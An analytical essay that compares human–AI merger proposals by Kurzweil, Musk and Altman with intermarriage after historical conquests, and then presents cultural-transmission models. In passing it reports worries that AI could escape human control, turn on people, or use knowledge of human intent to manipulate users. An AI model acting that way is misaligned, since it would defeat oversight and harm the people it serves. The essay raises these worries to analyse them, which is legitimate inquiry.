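# Would merging with AI blend human and machine values? The comparison with intermarriage after conquest

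## What merger proposals promise and how they resemble intermarriage

A human–AI merger is any arrangement meant to make people and artificial intelligence, which today are user and tool, act as one agent or at least as one side. Several prominent technologists expect or want such a merger. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has forecast one for around 2045. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016 with the long-term aim of a merger. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called merging "probably our best-case scenario". Musk and Altman both propose it partly as a safety measure, because they argue that people who have merged with a powerful AI would have less to fear from it than people who have not.

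The hope resembles what has happened after some conquests. Conquerors have often married into the population they ruled, and sometimes their descendants adopted its language and customs. In other cases, the ways of the conquered died out. If AI is going to be the stronger party, humans would want their own ways to survive, so it would help to know why those of some conquered peoples did and others did not.

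Merger advocates seldom mention intermarriage. Altman doesn't mention it in his post on merging, nor does OpenAI in its later statement about investing in brain interfaces. It would be wrong to attribute the comparison to advocates, because it is an analyst's tool for testing their hope.

### The proposals

Kurzweil's version is a forecast based on the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that biological and machine intelligence would merge and that most "human" intelligence would then be non-biological. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his date of about 2045 and expects nanotechnology to extend the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving people millions of times the computing power they were born with. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which information technology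 gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his count, a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the first book came out.

This argument is about capacity, since cheap computing might make a vast extension of the brain affordable but would not determine what the extension aims at. In the opening pages of the 2024 book, the AI is an addition to the human mind, with no aims of its own to reconcile with human ones. In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain interface that would not require surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

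Musk's argument for merging starts from the dangers of AI. He made it most fully in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 article for which the blogger Tim Urban interviewed him. He said AI is "obviously going to surpass human intelligence by a lot", after which a small group might monopolise it or it might escape human control. People, meanwhile, communicate with machines very slowly, with two thumbs on a phone. Musk thinks this is dangerous because a slow link keeps the AI separate from us, and the more separate it is, "the more likely it is to turn on us". With a fast link, the AI would stop being "other" and become "you". It would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older brain structures involved in hunger and fear. If billions of people had such links, AI power would be widely spread, and the outcome would depend on what large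 numbers of humans wanted.

When Urban pointed out that computers would still think far faster than people, Musk conceded that a fast interface would not solve all problems but called it "directionally correct". He said the alternative was to end up like a house cat, and added that this would be a good outcome.

In later statements, Musk kept the bandwidth argument but changed its purpose. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described Neuralink's mission as getting ahead of superhuman intelligence. At the company's presentation that July, according to Verdict, Musk said that people would be left behind "even in a benign AI scenario" and that an interface would give them "the option of merging with AI". A year later, in remarks published in CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People* (2020), he hoped for a world under "the combined will of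 the people of Earth". In a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*, he said that a person's output averages under one bit per second over a day and that a much higher rate would "better align collective human will with AI".

These are at least two different promises. People left behind by a benign AI lose standing, and an implant might help with that even if the AI's aims never changed. Protection from a hostile AI is harder because it requires changing the AI's aims or binding them to human ones, and a faster connection is only a means to that.

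Altman, in *The Merge*, a short blog post of 2017, reasoned from competition between species. If "two different species" both want to be dominant and only one can be, they "are going to have conflict". He therefore wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The other path he saw was for humanity to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

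Altman also thought the merge had already begun, citing phones that tell people what to do, social media feeds that determine how they feel and search engines that decide what they think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. These are odd examples to use in favor of merging, because nearly all the influence in them runs from the machine to the person. He wrote that people also "improve the AI", but that engineering can make it more capable without making it care about anyone. He did not explain how the members of the one team would come to care about each other.

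By 2026 Altman's word "merge" had become part of a company name. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), an announcement dated 15 January, concerns a research lab for brain–computer interfaces that Altman co-founded "in a personal capacity". OpenAI wrote that such interfaces would create a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". It described the lab's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience", and it expected AI software to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The announcement does not mention rival species or conflict, and its closest reference to values is the word "agency".

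The omission is weak evidence about what Altman now believes, because an investment notice is a poor place to bring up the displacement of humanity. It is better evidence about the product, which falls well short of what the 2017 post proposed. Someone whose intentions a machine can read quickly is still a user with a tool, even if the tool is very good.

### Three forms of merger

The word "merging" covers several arrangements. A *brain–computer interface* (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer and records brain activity, stimulates it, or both. Recording gives the machine read access to the brain, while stimulation gives it write access, the ability to change what the brain is doing. To judge which side will influence the other, it helps to ask first whether the machine has write access. Urban, who is mostly an enthusiast, pointed out in Wait But Why that write access might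 let a hacker alter a person's vote or identity without the person ever finding out, in what he called the scariest paragraph of his article.

A *human–AI team* is a person and an AI system that work on a task together through ordinary means such as text, speech or a screen. In *cognitive integration*, a person relies on an AI so steadily that its outputs work as part of their own memory, judgement or planning. This needs no special equipment and can grow out of teamwork without anyone choosing it. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot and checks every clause is working in a team, while one who no longer forms a view before asking the chatbot has gone some way towards integration.

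Altman's post covers nearly the whole range of merger proposals. He wrote that we could plug electrodes into our brains, "or we could all just become really ...". A critic objected in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that becoming best buddies with an AI "doesn't sound like a true merge". If merging means becoming one mind, the critic is right. But Altman's stated worry was conflict between two sides, and two parties can be on the same side without sharing a body, as married couples can be. Friendship with a chatbot would have to supply loyalty in both directions, which neither the post nor the objection discusses.

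Musk and Altman use similar terms but differ on whether merging with AI requires an implant. Musk said on a podcast in 2024 that people are "already a cyborg" because their phones and computers form an extra layer of thinking, so he too sees integration under way. But he considers the present link far too slow to matter and wants the implant to fix that. Altman's version of the merge can proceed with the existing link. Dean Ball took a position close to Altman's in *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He described the merge as a spectrum that might need only non-invasive devices, or perhaps just a breakthrough in user interface design. His precedent was writing, a technology that changed how people think without an implant.

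A brain implant is not in itself a merger. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance profiled Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink device. Vance wrote of AI "fused right into his brain". The device lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thought, which has meant a great deal to him. He is using a brain-computer interface, which does not require him and a machine to agree about anything.

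### The comparison, step by step

Intermarriage after conquest, reduced to an outline, goes like this:

1. Two groups of unequal power come to live together, usually because one has conquered the other.
2. Members of the two groups form unions.
3. The unions produce offspring, whom both parents raise and who learn from both.
4. Those offspring marry in their turn, and over several generations the two groups become one population.

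Altman's "two different species" fit the opening step of the comparison, and advocates mostly agree on which species will be stronger. They differ on whether the merger comes before or after that imbalance. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil's expectation that people will engineer their brain interfaces "aided by superhuman AI", which means superhuman AI would exist before the merger. Musk wanted to avoid this, and said in 2017 that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged interface. There may be little time left to merge first if Altman is right, since he told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

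The BCI, the team and the integrated user correspond to the unions, and all exist in some form. The comparison fits offspring worst. Altman comes closest to describing them when he writes that humans will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", but he could mean genetically enhanced humans or superhuman AI, since his post predicts both. If he means AI, then AI is both the rival species that humans should join and the child that humans produce. A writer in The Nation (2026) combined the two roles in paraphrasing the idea as humanity "becoming one with our digital progeny". In a marriage the spouse and the child are different people, and the child matters because it grows up with ties to both families and can pass on something from each.

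The counterpart of the child might instead be the person with the implant, whose mind is formed by both a human life and a machine. It might also be a later AI system that developers have trained on exchanges between people and an earlier system. In either case, somebody would have to show that the human contribution carries over, as a mother's language does to a child who hears it every day. Designing a descendant also differs from raising one, because a designer has to know in advance which traits to put in, while parents pass on many habits they could not have written down.

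The merger proposals also differ from intermarriage in pace. When Urban asked Musk why he had gone into brain interfaces and not genetics, Musk answered that genetics is "just too slow", because a human takes twenty years to become an adult and there is not that much time. Intermarriage is slow for the same reason. A conqueror's grandchildren might speak the local language when he had never learned more than a few words of it. The merger proposals need a comparable change within one lifetime, and on Musk's account in rather less.

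Other writers have compared the merge to couples, though not to marriage between peoples. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) likens Altman's single team to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that assimilates everyone it meets. It then turns to fiction about pairs who fuse, such as Greg Egan's story "Closer", in which two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and become one digital being. Intermarriage differs from this kind of fusion because both spouses stay more or less as they were, and the blending happens in their descendants.

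### Absorption, and holding values as against knowing them

Absorption is the outcome in which one side's language, customs or values largely disappear into the other's. Two peoples can stop fighting, intermarry and become a single population, yet still lose one of their two languages. Altman's two paths, the successful merge and the fading evolutionary branch, may therefore be less separate than he made them sound. Humans could merge peacefully with AI and still contribute almost nothing to the merged group's values.

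Kurzweil's prediction that most "human" intelligence will become non-biological seems to point towards absorption by the machine, but the part that does most of the computing need not supply the aims. Musk describes the cortex as serving the limbic system, the source of our wants, and he would have AI serve the whole person in the same way. He suggested in the 2024 interview that humans might matter to a superintelligence "as a source of will". On this picture, a small human part could direct an enormous artificial one. But this assumes that the newer, more powerful part will work for the older one, which is the claim most in need of proof. An AI that a company trained separately and then connected to a person would lack the shared history of the cortex and limbic system, which evolved together in bodies that lived or died as a unit.

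The human side needs to pass on its values, meaning what it aims at or cares about, and an agent can know what others value without caring about it. A governor sent to a conquered province may study its religion and law for years in order to rule it better, yet care about neither. A child who grows up there may know less of the law but feel bound by it. Both could pass an examination on local custom, but their behavior will differ when the custom becomes difficult to keep or the governor no longer needs the province's cooperation.

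An AI that can "interpret intent", in OpenAI's phrase, knows what people want in the way a governor knows the people he rules. That knowledge is useful to an assistant, but it would be just as useful to a system trying to manipulate the person. The wider channel Musk proposes would tell the AI more about what people want, sooner and in finer detail, but this alone wouldn't make the AI want it too. For that step, Musk relies on the comparison with the brain. Altman's team, whose members all "care about the well-being of everyone else", requires the kind of attachment that a child of intermarriage has to its family.

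Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the direct way to give an AI human values, which is to program it "to want what we want" before it improves itself beyond human control. They argued that human values are complex and that people find it hard to specify them. This difficulty can make merging look attractive. Parents in a mixed marriage pass values to their children through shared life, without having to specify them, and if values could pass to an AI in the same way, nobody would have to specify them for the AI either. If developers instead managed to build an aligned AI, one whose aims already agree with those of the people it serves, there would be no hostile species to merge with. Musk's worry about being left behind would remain, but Altman's worry about conflict would mostly be gone.

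The distinction applies to the human partner as well. Altman knew what the feeds on his phone were optimising for and did not endorse it, but by his own account he still became "extremely addicted to the internet". His habits had shifted somewhat towards the machine's objective, though it still conflicted with his values. He noted that his friends' young children had never had the attention span he missed and did not know to miss it.

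## What happened when conquerors married the conquered

Humans who merge with a stronger AI should want roughly the outcome that the Franks got from the Vikings on the Seine. The Vikings had the military advantage, but within about four generations their descendants spoke French and went to mass. By contrast, most descendants of the Aztecs speak Spanish, their conquerors' language. Both conquests produced many mixed families, so marriage alone can't explain the difference.

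Historians trace these changes through language, religion and names, and geneticists can now estimate ancestry. Nobody can measure what a tenth-century household cared about, so this section uses language and religion as imperfect substitutes for values. Language, religion and ancestry change independently of one another more often than one might expect.

### Conquerors who took up local ways

In 911 the Frankish king Charles the Simple granted land around the mouth of the Seine to Rollo, the leader of a Viking band. The settlers accepted "the religion, the language and the women of the Franks", according to van Houts (2023) in *Normandy 911–1144*. The change was complete by the 1020s, when William the Conqueror was born. According to Historic Royal Palaces, the charity that looks after the Tower of London, he had a Frankish mother and spoke Norman French as his first language.

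The phrase "accepted the women" gives little idea of how some of these unions began. In the early eleventh century, the churchman Dudo of Saint-Quentin wrote a history of the Norman dukes, which Fordham University publishes in translation. In it, Rollo destroys Bayeux and carries off spoils and captives, including Popa, the daughter of a "prince Berengar". She bears him his heir, William Longsword. Dudo gets many facts wrong, but he admired the ducal family and had little reason to make its founding union look worse than it was.

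The next generation married into the Frankish nobility as allies. William Longsword married a daughter of the count of Vermandois, and his sister married the duke of Aquitaine. McNair (2015) shows in *The politics of being Norman in the reign of Richard the Fearless* that William used these in-laws in Frankish politics much as any other magnate would. A lament written soon after William's death calls his son "count of Rouen". The family seems to have claimed this Frankish title for itself, since there was probably no count there when Rollo arrived.

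Then the process partly reversed. A rival had William murdered in 942. His heir, Richard, was about ten, and the neighbours seized his lands. In the 960s Richard fought another war, which he apparently won only with the help of Viking allies. McNair argues that Richard's court concluded that fitting in with the Franks had failed and began deliberately promoting a "Norman" identity, partly to attract warriors newly arrived from Scandinavia. New arrivals could therefore give rulers a reason to emphasise difference again, even after half a century of mixing. The Norman identity lasted for centuries, but the newcomers didn't preserve the Scandinavian language, and the people who called themselves Norman spoke French.

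Scholars disagree about how many Norse settlers Normandy absorbed. The French archaeologist Vincent Carpentier puts the number on the lower Seine at a few hundred, or one or two thousand at most. Gammeltoft, in *Stednavne fanget i ideologisk konflikt* (Danish for "place names caught in an ideological conflict"), thinks this is far too low. He estimates that Normandy has 1,300 to 1,500 place names of Scandinavian formation, about 2% of the total. At least 900 are around the lower Seine, so a few hundred settlers would have had to name several places each. A name also survives only if a community keeps using it. His argument is strong against the lowest figure but weaker against two thousand, and his count is preliminary. If he is right, though, the case is more striking, because a Scandinavian-speaking society big enough to leave names across most of the region gave up its language in little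 more than a century.

Some of the settlers were women. According to a University of Nottingham (2019) lecture on the Viking settlements, place names in Normandy and in the Danelaw, the part of England under Scandinavian control, preserve the Scandinavian names of women as well as men. Some of these women may have been the daughters of mixed couples. If others arrived as settlers, some Norman children had two Norse-speaking parents, and their descendants still gave up Norse. In the Danelaw, *Subdividing Y-chromosome haplogroup R1a1 reveals Norse Viking dispersal lineages in Britain* found two Norse male lineages over-represented, although whole-genome studies show no matching signal. One explanation is that more men than women came and had children with local women, which would leave a clearer mark on the male line than on overall ancestry.

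The Normans, who by then spoke French, conquered England in 1066. *Problems of Integration within the Lands Ruled by the Norman and Angevin Kings* (Gillingham, 2005) calls the near-total dispossession of the old English elite unparalleled in European history. In about 1125 the historian William of Malmesbury wrote that no Englishman was an earl, a bishop or an abbot. Half a century later the king's treasurer, Richard FitzNigel, reported that he could hardly tell the two peoples apart.

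FitzNigel's remark comes from the *Dialogue of the Exchequer*, which Fordham University also publishes in translation. The book is a manual of royal finance written as a conversation between a master and a pupil. After the conquest, Englishmen had ambushed Normans in the woods, so the crown imposed a large fine on any district where a Norman was secretly killed and nobody produced the killer. The pupil asks whether the fine also applies when the victim is English. The master replies that it originally did not, but that the two peoples have lived together and "mutually married" for so long that one can hardly tell "who is of English and who of Norman race", so officials now levy the fine in almost every such case.

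FitzNigel limits this to freemen. He excludes villeins, a large part of the population, who were peasants unable to leave their station without their lord's consent. He also had a motive for saying it, since the treasury collected more money if any freeman found dead might be Norman. Other writers support him, however. Gillingham cites the abbot Aelred of Rievaulx, who was already describing bishops, lords and knights descended from both peoples in the 1160s.

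No king seems to have planned this. The courtier Walter Map credited Henry I with making peace by arranging marriages, but Gillingham finds no evidence of a marriage policy towards the barons, and no ban on mixed marriage. Henry did marry Matilda, whom people associated with the old English line, and wits at court called the couple Godric and Godgiva. Law probably did more to bring the two peoples together. William the Conqueror had claimed to be the lawful heir of the English king Edward, so he kept the kingdom and its laws, and his followers held their estates under those laws. William tried to learn English and failed. The next generation of incomers learned it fairly quickly, while ambitious natives learned French.

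Gillingham finds it surprising that the identity of the conquered prevailed. The conquerors' descendants called themselves English, though people went on describing the kings as Normans into the 1190s. But the old English ruling class was gone, and the manners, schooling and literature of the new one were largely French. The historian Richard Southern even called twelfth-century England "a colony of the French intellectual empire". A people can give a mixed society its name while supplying much less of its culture. Similarly, a merged intelligence might be called human even if far fewer of its values came from humans than the name suggests.

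England also had something like a control group. French-speaking Jews came from Rouen after the conquest but did not marry into the population, because their religion and the Christian authorities both forbade it. In 1222 a church council had a deacon burned for converting to Judaism, which he had done for love. The Jews remained a separate people through the massacres of 1190, until Edward I expelled them a century later. The comparison is only suggestive, because they also depended on royal protection and faced growing hatred, which may have helped keep them separate.

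The Tuoba of north China are the case in which a ruler tried to have his own people absorbed by the conquered. They belonged to the Xianbei, a people of the northern steppe frontier, and founded the Northern Wei dynasty in 386. In the 490s Emperor Xiaowen moved the capital south to Luoyang, banned Xianbei speech at court, took women from the great Chinese families into his palace and married his brothers into such families. Many historians have treated this as a textbook example of Sinicization, the adoption of Chinese ways.

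Soojung Han (2025), in *Cosmopolitanism and imperial women in the Sixteen Kingdoms and the Northern Dynasties*, reads the dynasty's marriages differently, as a way for rulers to tie both Chinese and non-Chinese elites to the throne. The rulers also knew that a wife's relatives could gain influence through her. By dynastic custom, the court put a prince's mother to death when he became heir, a practice that historians usually explain as a defence against her relatives. This did not prevent all such influence. The regent in Xiaowen's youth was his foster-grandmother, the Empress Dowager Feng, whose family was of Chinese descent and who had entered the palace after the Northern Wei defeated her family's state. Xiaowen's enthusiasm for Chinese ways may have come from her, though this is a guess.

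Xiaowen's ban on speaking Xianbei had much less effect than its reputation suggests. *The Death of a Language?* (Choi, 2024) finds from the wording of the 495 ban that it covered only officials under thirty, and only at court. The penalty was dismissal or loss of rank. Everybody could still speak Xianbei at home, and the soldiers had little time to learn another language because Xiaowen kept them on campaign against the south for much of his remaining four years.

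Choi names several people who spoke Xianbei after the ban. Yu Jin, who was about two years old when it was imposed, talked to rebels in their own languages as an adult. Changsun Jian, born in Luoyang to a branch of the imperial clan, spoke Xianbei when he received an envoy from the south, and an interpreter translated his words into Chinese. Some Chinese officials learned Xianbei too. One of them, Sun Qian, rose as secretary to the warlord Gao Huan, who was of Chinese descent but Xianbei in culture. The evidence that Xiaowen's grandson, Emperor Xiaoming, spoke Xianbei is weaker. It depends on a story about a foreign monk fluent in "the barbarian language", which Choi argues was Xianbei rather than a Central Asian language.

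A later official history also records that Chinese influence had made Xianbei commands hard to use in the army, so the government wrote the language down and had people teach it to each other. Choi takes this as proof that soldiers still needed the language. It is at least as good evidence that they were forgetting it, since fluent speakers would not have needed lessons. Frontier soldiers who felt that the court had neglected them since the reforms revolted in the 520s, and the dynasty split about forty years after the ban. Choi notes that a people usually takes about three generations, or ninety years, to lose its language. The Xianbei did eventually lose theirs, but more slowly than the edict implied and mostly for other reasons.

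### Conquerors whose language and religion prevailed

Spaniards in Mexico were a small minority, like the Normans in England, and they had children with local women from the start. The Spanish crown expressly permitted intermarriage from 1514. Ziyatdinov, Torres, Alegre-Díaz and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Genotyping, sequencing and analysis of 140,000 adults from Mexico City* that about two thirds of the ancestry of people in Mexico City today is Indigenous. But in the 2020 national census, only about 6% of Mexicans aged three or over spoke an Indigenous language. The conquerors' language prevailed even though most of the ancestry came from the conquered.

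In some places the mixing was extremely lopsided. Carvajal-Carmona and colleagues (2000), in *Strong Amerind/White Sex Bias and a Possible Sephardic Contribution among the Founders of a Population in Northwest Colombia*, compared DNA that passes only from father to son with DNA that passes only through mothers. In the Colombian region of Antioquia, about 94% of the male lines came from Europe, while about 90% of the female lines were Indigenous. Nearly all the founding fathers were Spaniards and nearly all the founding mothers were not, and the region speaks Spanish. (Whether languages generally follow fathers is a question for the next section.)

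Marriage was only one cause of these changes. Epidemics killed a large part of the Indigenous population in the first century after the conquest, which made it easier for a small group of newcomers to prevail, and the Church taught, baptised and punished people. The change of language was also slow. When Mexico became independent in 1821, most of its people probably still spoke Indigenous languages. Much of the shift to Spanish came later, under a state that used it in schools and offices.

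Paraguay is the exception. The Spaniards who founded Asunción in 1537 took Guaraní women as wives, concubines and servants, much as their countrymen did elsewhere. But the colony was poor and remote, so few Spaniards followed them. The settlers' children grew up among Guaraní speakers, and most Paraguayans, including people with no Indigenous identity, still speak Guaraní alongside Spanish. They did not keep the mothers' religion, however, and are overwhelmingly Christian.

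Turkish Anatolia shows that conquerors can bring lasting change while contributing little ancestry. Turkish-speaking groups settled there in large numbers after their victory over the Byzantine army at Manzikert in 1071. In *A genetic probe into the ancient and medieval history of Southern Europe and West Asia*, Lazaridis, Alpaslan-Roodenberg and colleagues (2022) estimate that these migrants contributed between 9% and 22% of the ancestry of people in Turkey today. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much of the migrants' own ancestry was Central Asian. That component makes up about 9% of present-day Turkish ancestry, and between 41% and 100% of the ancestry in ancient samples from Central Asia. If it made up all of the migrants' ancestry, they contributed 9%. If it made up 41%, they contributed 9 divided by 0.41, or about 22%.

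Most of the ancestors of modern Turks were already in the region, speaking Greek, Armenian and other languages, and at some point their families adopted Turkish and Islam, in some cases through marriage. Under Islamic law a Muslim man could marry a Christian woman and their children were Muslims, while a Christian man had to convert to marry a Muslim. Conversion outside marriage also brought relief from the poll tax and access to office. The historian Rustam Shukurov has argued in his essay *Harem Christianity* (2013) that Greek mothers in the palace made several Seljuk sultans familiar with Greek and with Christianity. If he is right, even rulers raised by Christian women governed as Muslims and left a Muslim dynasty.

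Here too, language and religion did not always match. Some Orthodox Christians spoke Turkish and wrote it in Greek letters. Large Greek and Armenian communities lasted into the twentieth century, until the Armenian genocide and the compulsory exchange of populations with Greece in 1923 destroyed or removed most of them. Much of modern Turkey's near-uniformity therefore came from killing and expulsion, and only the earlier history is about blending.

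Sometimes the newcomers outnumber the locals. *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool* estimates that people from the continental North Sea coast supplied 76% to 86% of the ancestry at early medieval sites in England, depending on the method. They mixed with the local British population, but their share of the ancestry was so large that it is not surprising England came to speak English.

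### Marriage without absorption, and absorption without marriage

The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, tried to avoid the fate of the Tuoba. They lived in garrison quarters under their own military organisation, the banners, and the Qing dynasty restricted marriage between banner families and Chinese civilians until 1902. The restrictions were looser for men than for women, and some banner families were Chinese. This separation did little to preserve the Manchu language. In the eighteenth century emperors were scolding young Manchus for speaking it poorly, and by the nineteenth most Manchus in Beijing spoke Chinese from childhood. Their neighbours, the markets and most of the paperwork were Chinese, and a Manchu mother could do little to counter that influence. The historian Mark Elliott argues in *The Manchu Way* (2001) that a separate Manchu identity nevertheless persisted, because the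 banner system gave it legal and economic consequences.

A small group did keep Manchu, or a close relative of it. In 1764 the Qing court sent about a thousand soldiers of the Sibe, another Manchurian people, to the far west with their families. They lived there among Turkic and Mongol neighbours, a long way from any Chinese city, and some of their descendants still speak the language.

Egypt under the Mamluks shows something like the reverse. From 1250 to 1517 its rulers were soldiers who had come as slaves, mostly boys from the steppe and later from the Caucasus. They learned Islam and soldiering in barracks and were freed when their training ended. Many married and had children in Egypt. Their sons were born free and Muslim, which in principle barred them from the ruling corps, so the corps replaced itself by buying more boys. There were exceptions, especially among sultans, whose sons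 often succeeded them. Most Mamluks' sons, though, blended into Arabic-speaking society. This absorption scarcely affected the corps, which still spoke Turkic or Circassian after more than two centuries. The historian Ibn Taghribirdi, whose father had been a leading Mamluk commander, wrote the history of the regime in Arabic.

Alexander the Great promoted intermarriage on a large scale, with little result. At Susa in 324 BC he married two Persian royal women and had about eighty of his companions marry Iranian noblewomen. He also gave wedding gifts to more than ten thousand soldiers who already had Asian partners. He died the next year, and most of the officers seem to have left their wives, though the evidence is largely that the women disappear from the sources. Seleucus stayed with his wife, Apama, and their son inherited an empire. Soldiers and colonists kept coming and the kings rewarded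 those who spoke Greek, so it became the language of government and city life across much of the Near East with little help from the marriages.

The ancient historian Arrian reports that when Alexander sent his veterans home, he told them to leave behind their children by Asian women and promised to bring the boys up in the Macedonian manner. He evidently thought that upbringing would decide which people they belonged to.

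In British India, unions between British men and Indian women became less common as the British grew stronger. The best-known figures come from William Dalrymple's *White Mughals* (2002), which draws on the wills of East India Company men. About one in three wills mentioned an Indian wife or companion from 1780 to 1785, one in four from 1805 to 1810, and one in six by 1830. By the middle of the century, such mentions had almost disappeared.

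Wills are a poor sample of a society. Most men who died in India left none, and a will records only what a man was prepared to acknowledge, so some of the fall may reflect growing embarrassment rather than fewer relationships. In *Sex and the Family in Colonial India* (2006), the historian Durba Ghosh points out that many of the women were servants or slaves, that the men's records often leave out their names, and that anxiety about race existed from early on. Her criticism counts against the idea of an early golden age of equality more than against the timing of the decline.

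The Company's own rules support the same conclusion. In the 1790s it barred men with an Indian parent from its higher civil and military posts. Earlier, British officials at Indian courts had needed allies who knew the place, and marrying into a good local family was one way to get them. This need shrank as the Company defeated its rivals, and more British women came out to India. Fathers who could afford it also sent their mixed children to Britain. James Kirkpatrick, the Company's representative at Hyderabad, had married a noblewoman, Khair un-Nissa. In 1805 their two small children sailed for England, where they grew up as Christians and never saw their mother again.

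### Force

Many of the women did not choose these unions. Popa was part of the spoils of Bayeux. In 1519 the defeated rulers of Tabasco gave Hernán Cortés twenty women, among them Malintzin, who became his interpreter and bore him a son. Soojung Han notes that Chinggis Khan took two daughters of a Tatar leader as principal wives after defeating the Tatars. The brides at Susa had as little say as most royal brides. A concubine in a Company officer's house might be his property.

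Force did not settle which culture won. Popa's son governed a land that was turning French, while Malintzin's son was brought up Spanish. When a conquered people's language survived, it was often through women the conquerors had seized, and nobody at the time would have described the arrangement to those women as a merger. So the pattern does not require the partners to have cared for each other, which should worry anyone who takes comfort from it.

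### The conditions that differed

| Conquerors | Numbers beside the locals | Arrivals from home afterwards | Their own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norse in Normandy | Minority, size disputed | Some, at least until the 960s | Gone soon after 1000 |
| Normans in England | Small minority | Regular until the loss of Normandy in 1204 | Faded over about three centuries |
| Tuoba in north China | Small minority | Few | Lost, well after the ban of 495 |
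| Anglo-Saxons in England | Majority of ancestry at early medieval sites | Possibly over a long period | Prevailed |
| Spaniards in Mexico | Small minority | Continuous for three centuries | Prevailed |
| Spaniards in Paraguay | Very small minority | Few | Shares the country with Guaraní |
| Turks in Anatolia | Minority | Repeated waves | Prevailed |
| Manchus in China | Very small minority | Few | Almost gone |
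| Mamluks in Egypt | Very small minority | Constant, by purchase | Kept in the corps, lost among the sons |
| British in India | Very small minority | Constant | Kept |

The conquerors' share of the population only partly explains whose culture prevailed. If newcomers greatly outnumber the locals, their culture probably prevails, as in early England. But some small minorities of conquerors disappeared into the local population, while others converted it to their own culture.

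The cases divide more clearly by whether the conquerors kept receiving newcomers. Nearly all the conquerors who kept their language had a supply of new people who had never learned the local ways, whether from Castile, the steppe or the slave market. Most of the Tuoba and the Manchus had already moved to China, so few were left to follow. Normandy and England fit less well. New Vikings did come to Normandy, but their language died anyway, and FitzNigel was writing in England while newcomers could still cross the Channel. New arrivals seem to slow absorption, but to stop it only where they keep coming and hold the best positions.

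Who raised the children clearly mattered, since Alexander, Cortés and Kirkpatrick all went to great trouble over it. Paraguay shows what happened when fathers left child-rearing to mothers and servants. But the influence of society outside the home could outweigh that of the people who raised the children. Manchu parents in Chinese cities failed to pass on their language, and Greek mothers did not make the Seljuk state Christian.

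That outside world largely rewarded whatever had status, and military victory did not always confer it. Norman lords held title to their land under English law, and Xianbei princes could learn how to govern from the Chinese classics. But in the 520s, when generals who spoke Xianbei were competing for the throne, a clever Chinese official learned Xianbei. In Mexico and Anatolia, the conquerors' religion and law gave access to most opportunities, so local families had reason to change and the newcomers had very little.

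Dependence is the condition most relevant to AI. The Normans needed people who knew English law and land, and the Northern Wei needed officials who could tax millions of Chinese farmers. Such rulers had to learn something from the people they ruled. But as the British in India came to depend less on Indians, they married them less often and excluded their mixed sons. A merger that begins while AI still needs people might not last after that need ends.

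Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, particularly when the conditions tend to occur together. Conquerors with a steady supply of people from home usually depend less on the locals, bring their own wives and teachers, and can keep their own customs in fashion. It is hard to say which of these determined the outcome in Mexico. Paraguay is the closest to an experiment because it had the same conquerors, Church and kind of unions as Mexico but far fewer arrivals, and even there the language was the only part of the local culture that survived.

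## Why mixed unions favour one side

Unlike a historian, a modeller can change one condition of a conquest, such as numbers or status, while holding the others fixed. Geneticists and economists have used this method to study which partner's traits the children of mixed couples carry on, and how the whole population changes over many generations. Their results differ for genes and for culture, and are sometimes opposite.

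### Transmission within the family

The basic model of culture comes from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two Stanford geneticists who published their first models in 1973 and set out the theory in their book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). Public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted their work, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), a review that Feldman co-wrote. They wanted a theory of what children learn from their parents that was as exact as the theory of what children inherit genetically.

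Suppose that a share p of adults have trait A, such as a language or a religion, and the rest have the alternative, B. If people marry at random, both partners have A in p² of couples, and exactly one has it in 2p(1 − p) of them. Two A parents always have an A child and two B parents never do. A mixed couple passes on A with probability b. The share with A in the next generation is then

p' = p² + 2p(1 − p)b

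and subtracting p gives the change:

p' − p = p(1 − p)(2b − 1)

The last factor measures transmission bias, the tendency of mixed couples to pass on one partner's trait more often than the other's. If b is one half, nothing changes except by chance. If b is higher, A spreads until everybody has it, and if b is lower, A dies out. The share p affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

If a group makes up 5% of the population and mixed couples pass on its trait 60% of the time, the trait reaches a majority in the 16th generation. If they pass it on 40% of the time, hardly anyone has it by then.

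| Generation | b = 0.6 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6, with half marrying within their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 11.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| 10th | 25.3% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 16th | 52.3% | 0.15% | 19.7% |

The last column adds endogamy, or marriage within one's own group. If a share F of people always marry within their group and the rest marry at random, there are only (1 − F) times as many mixed couples as before. The bias operates only in mixed couples, so the change shrinks in the same proportion:

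p' − p = p(1 − p)(2b − 1)(1 − F)

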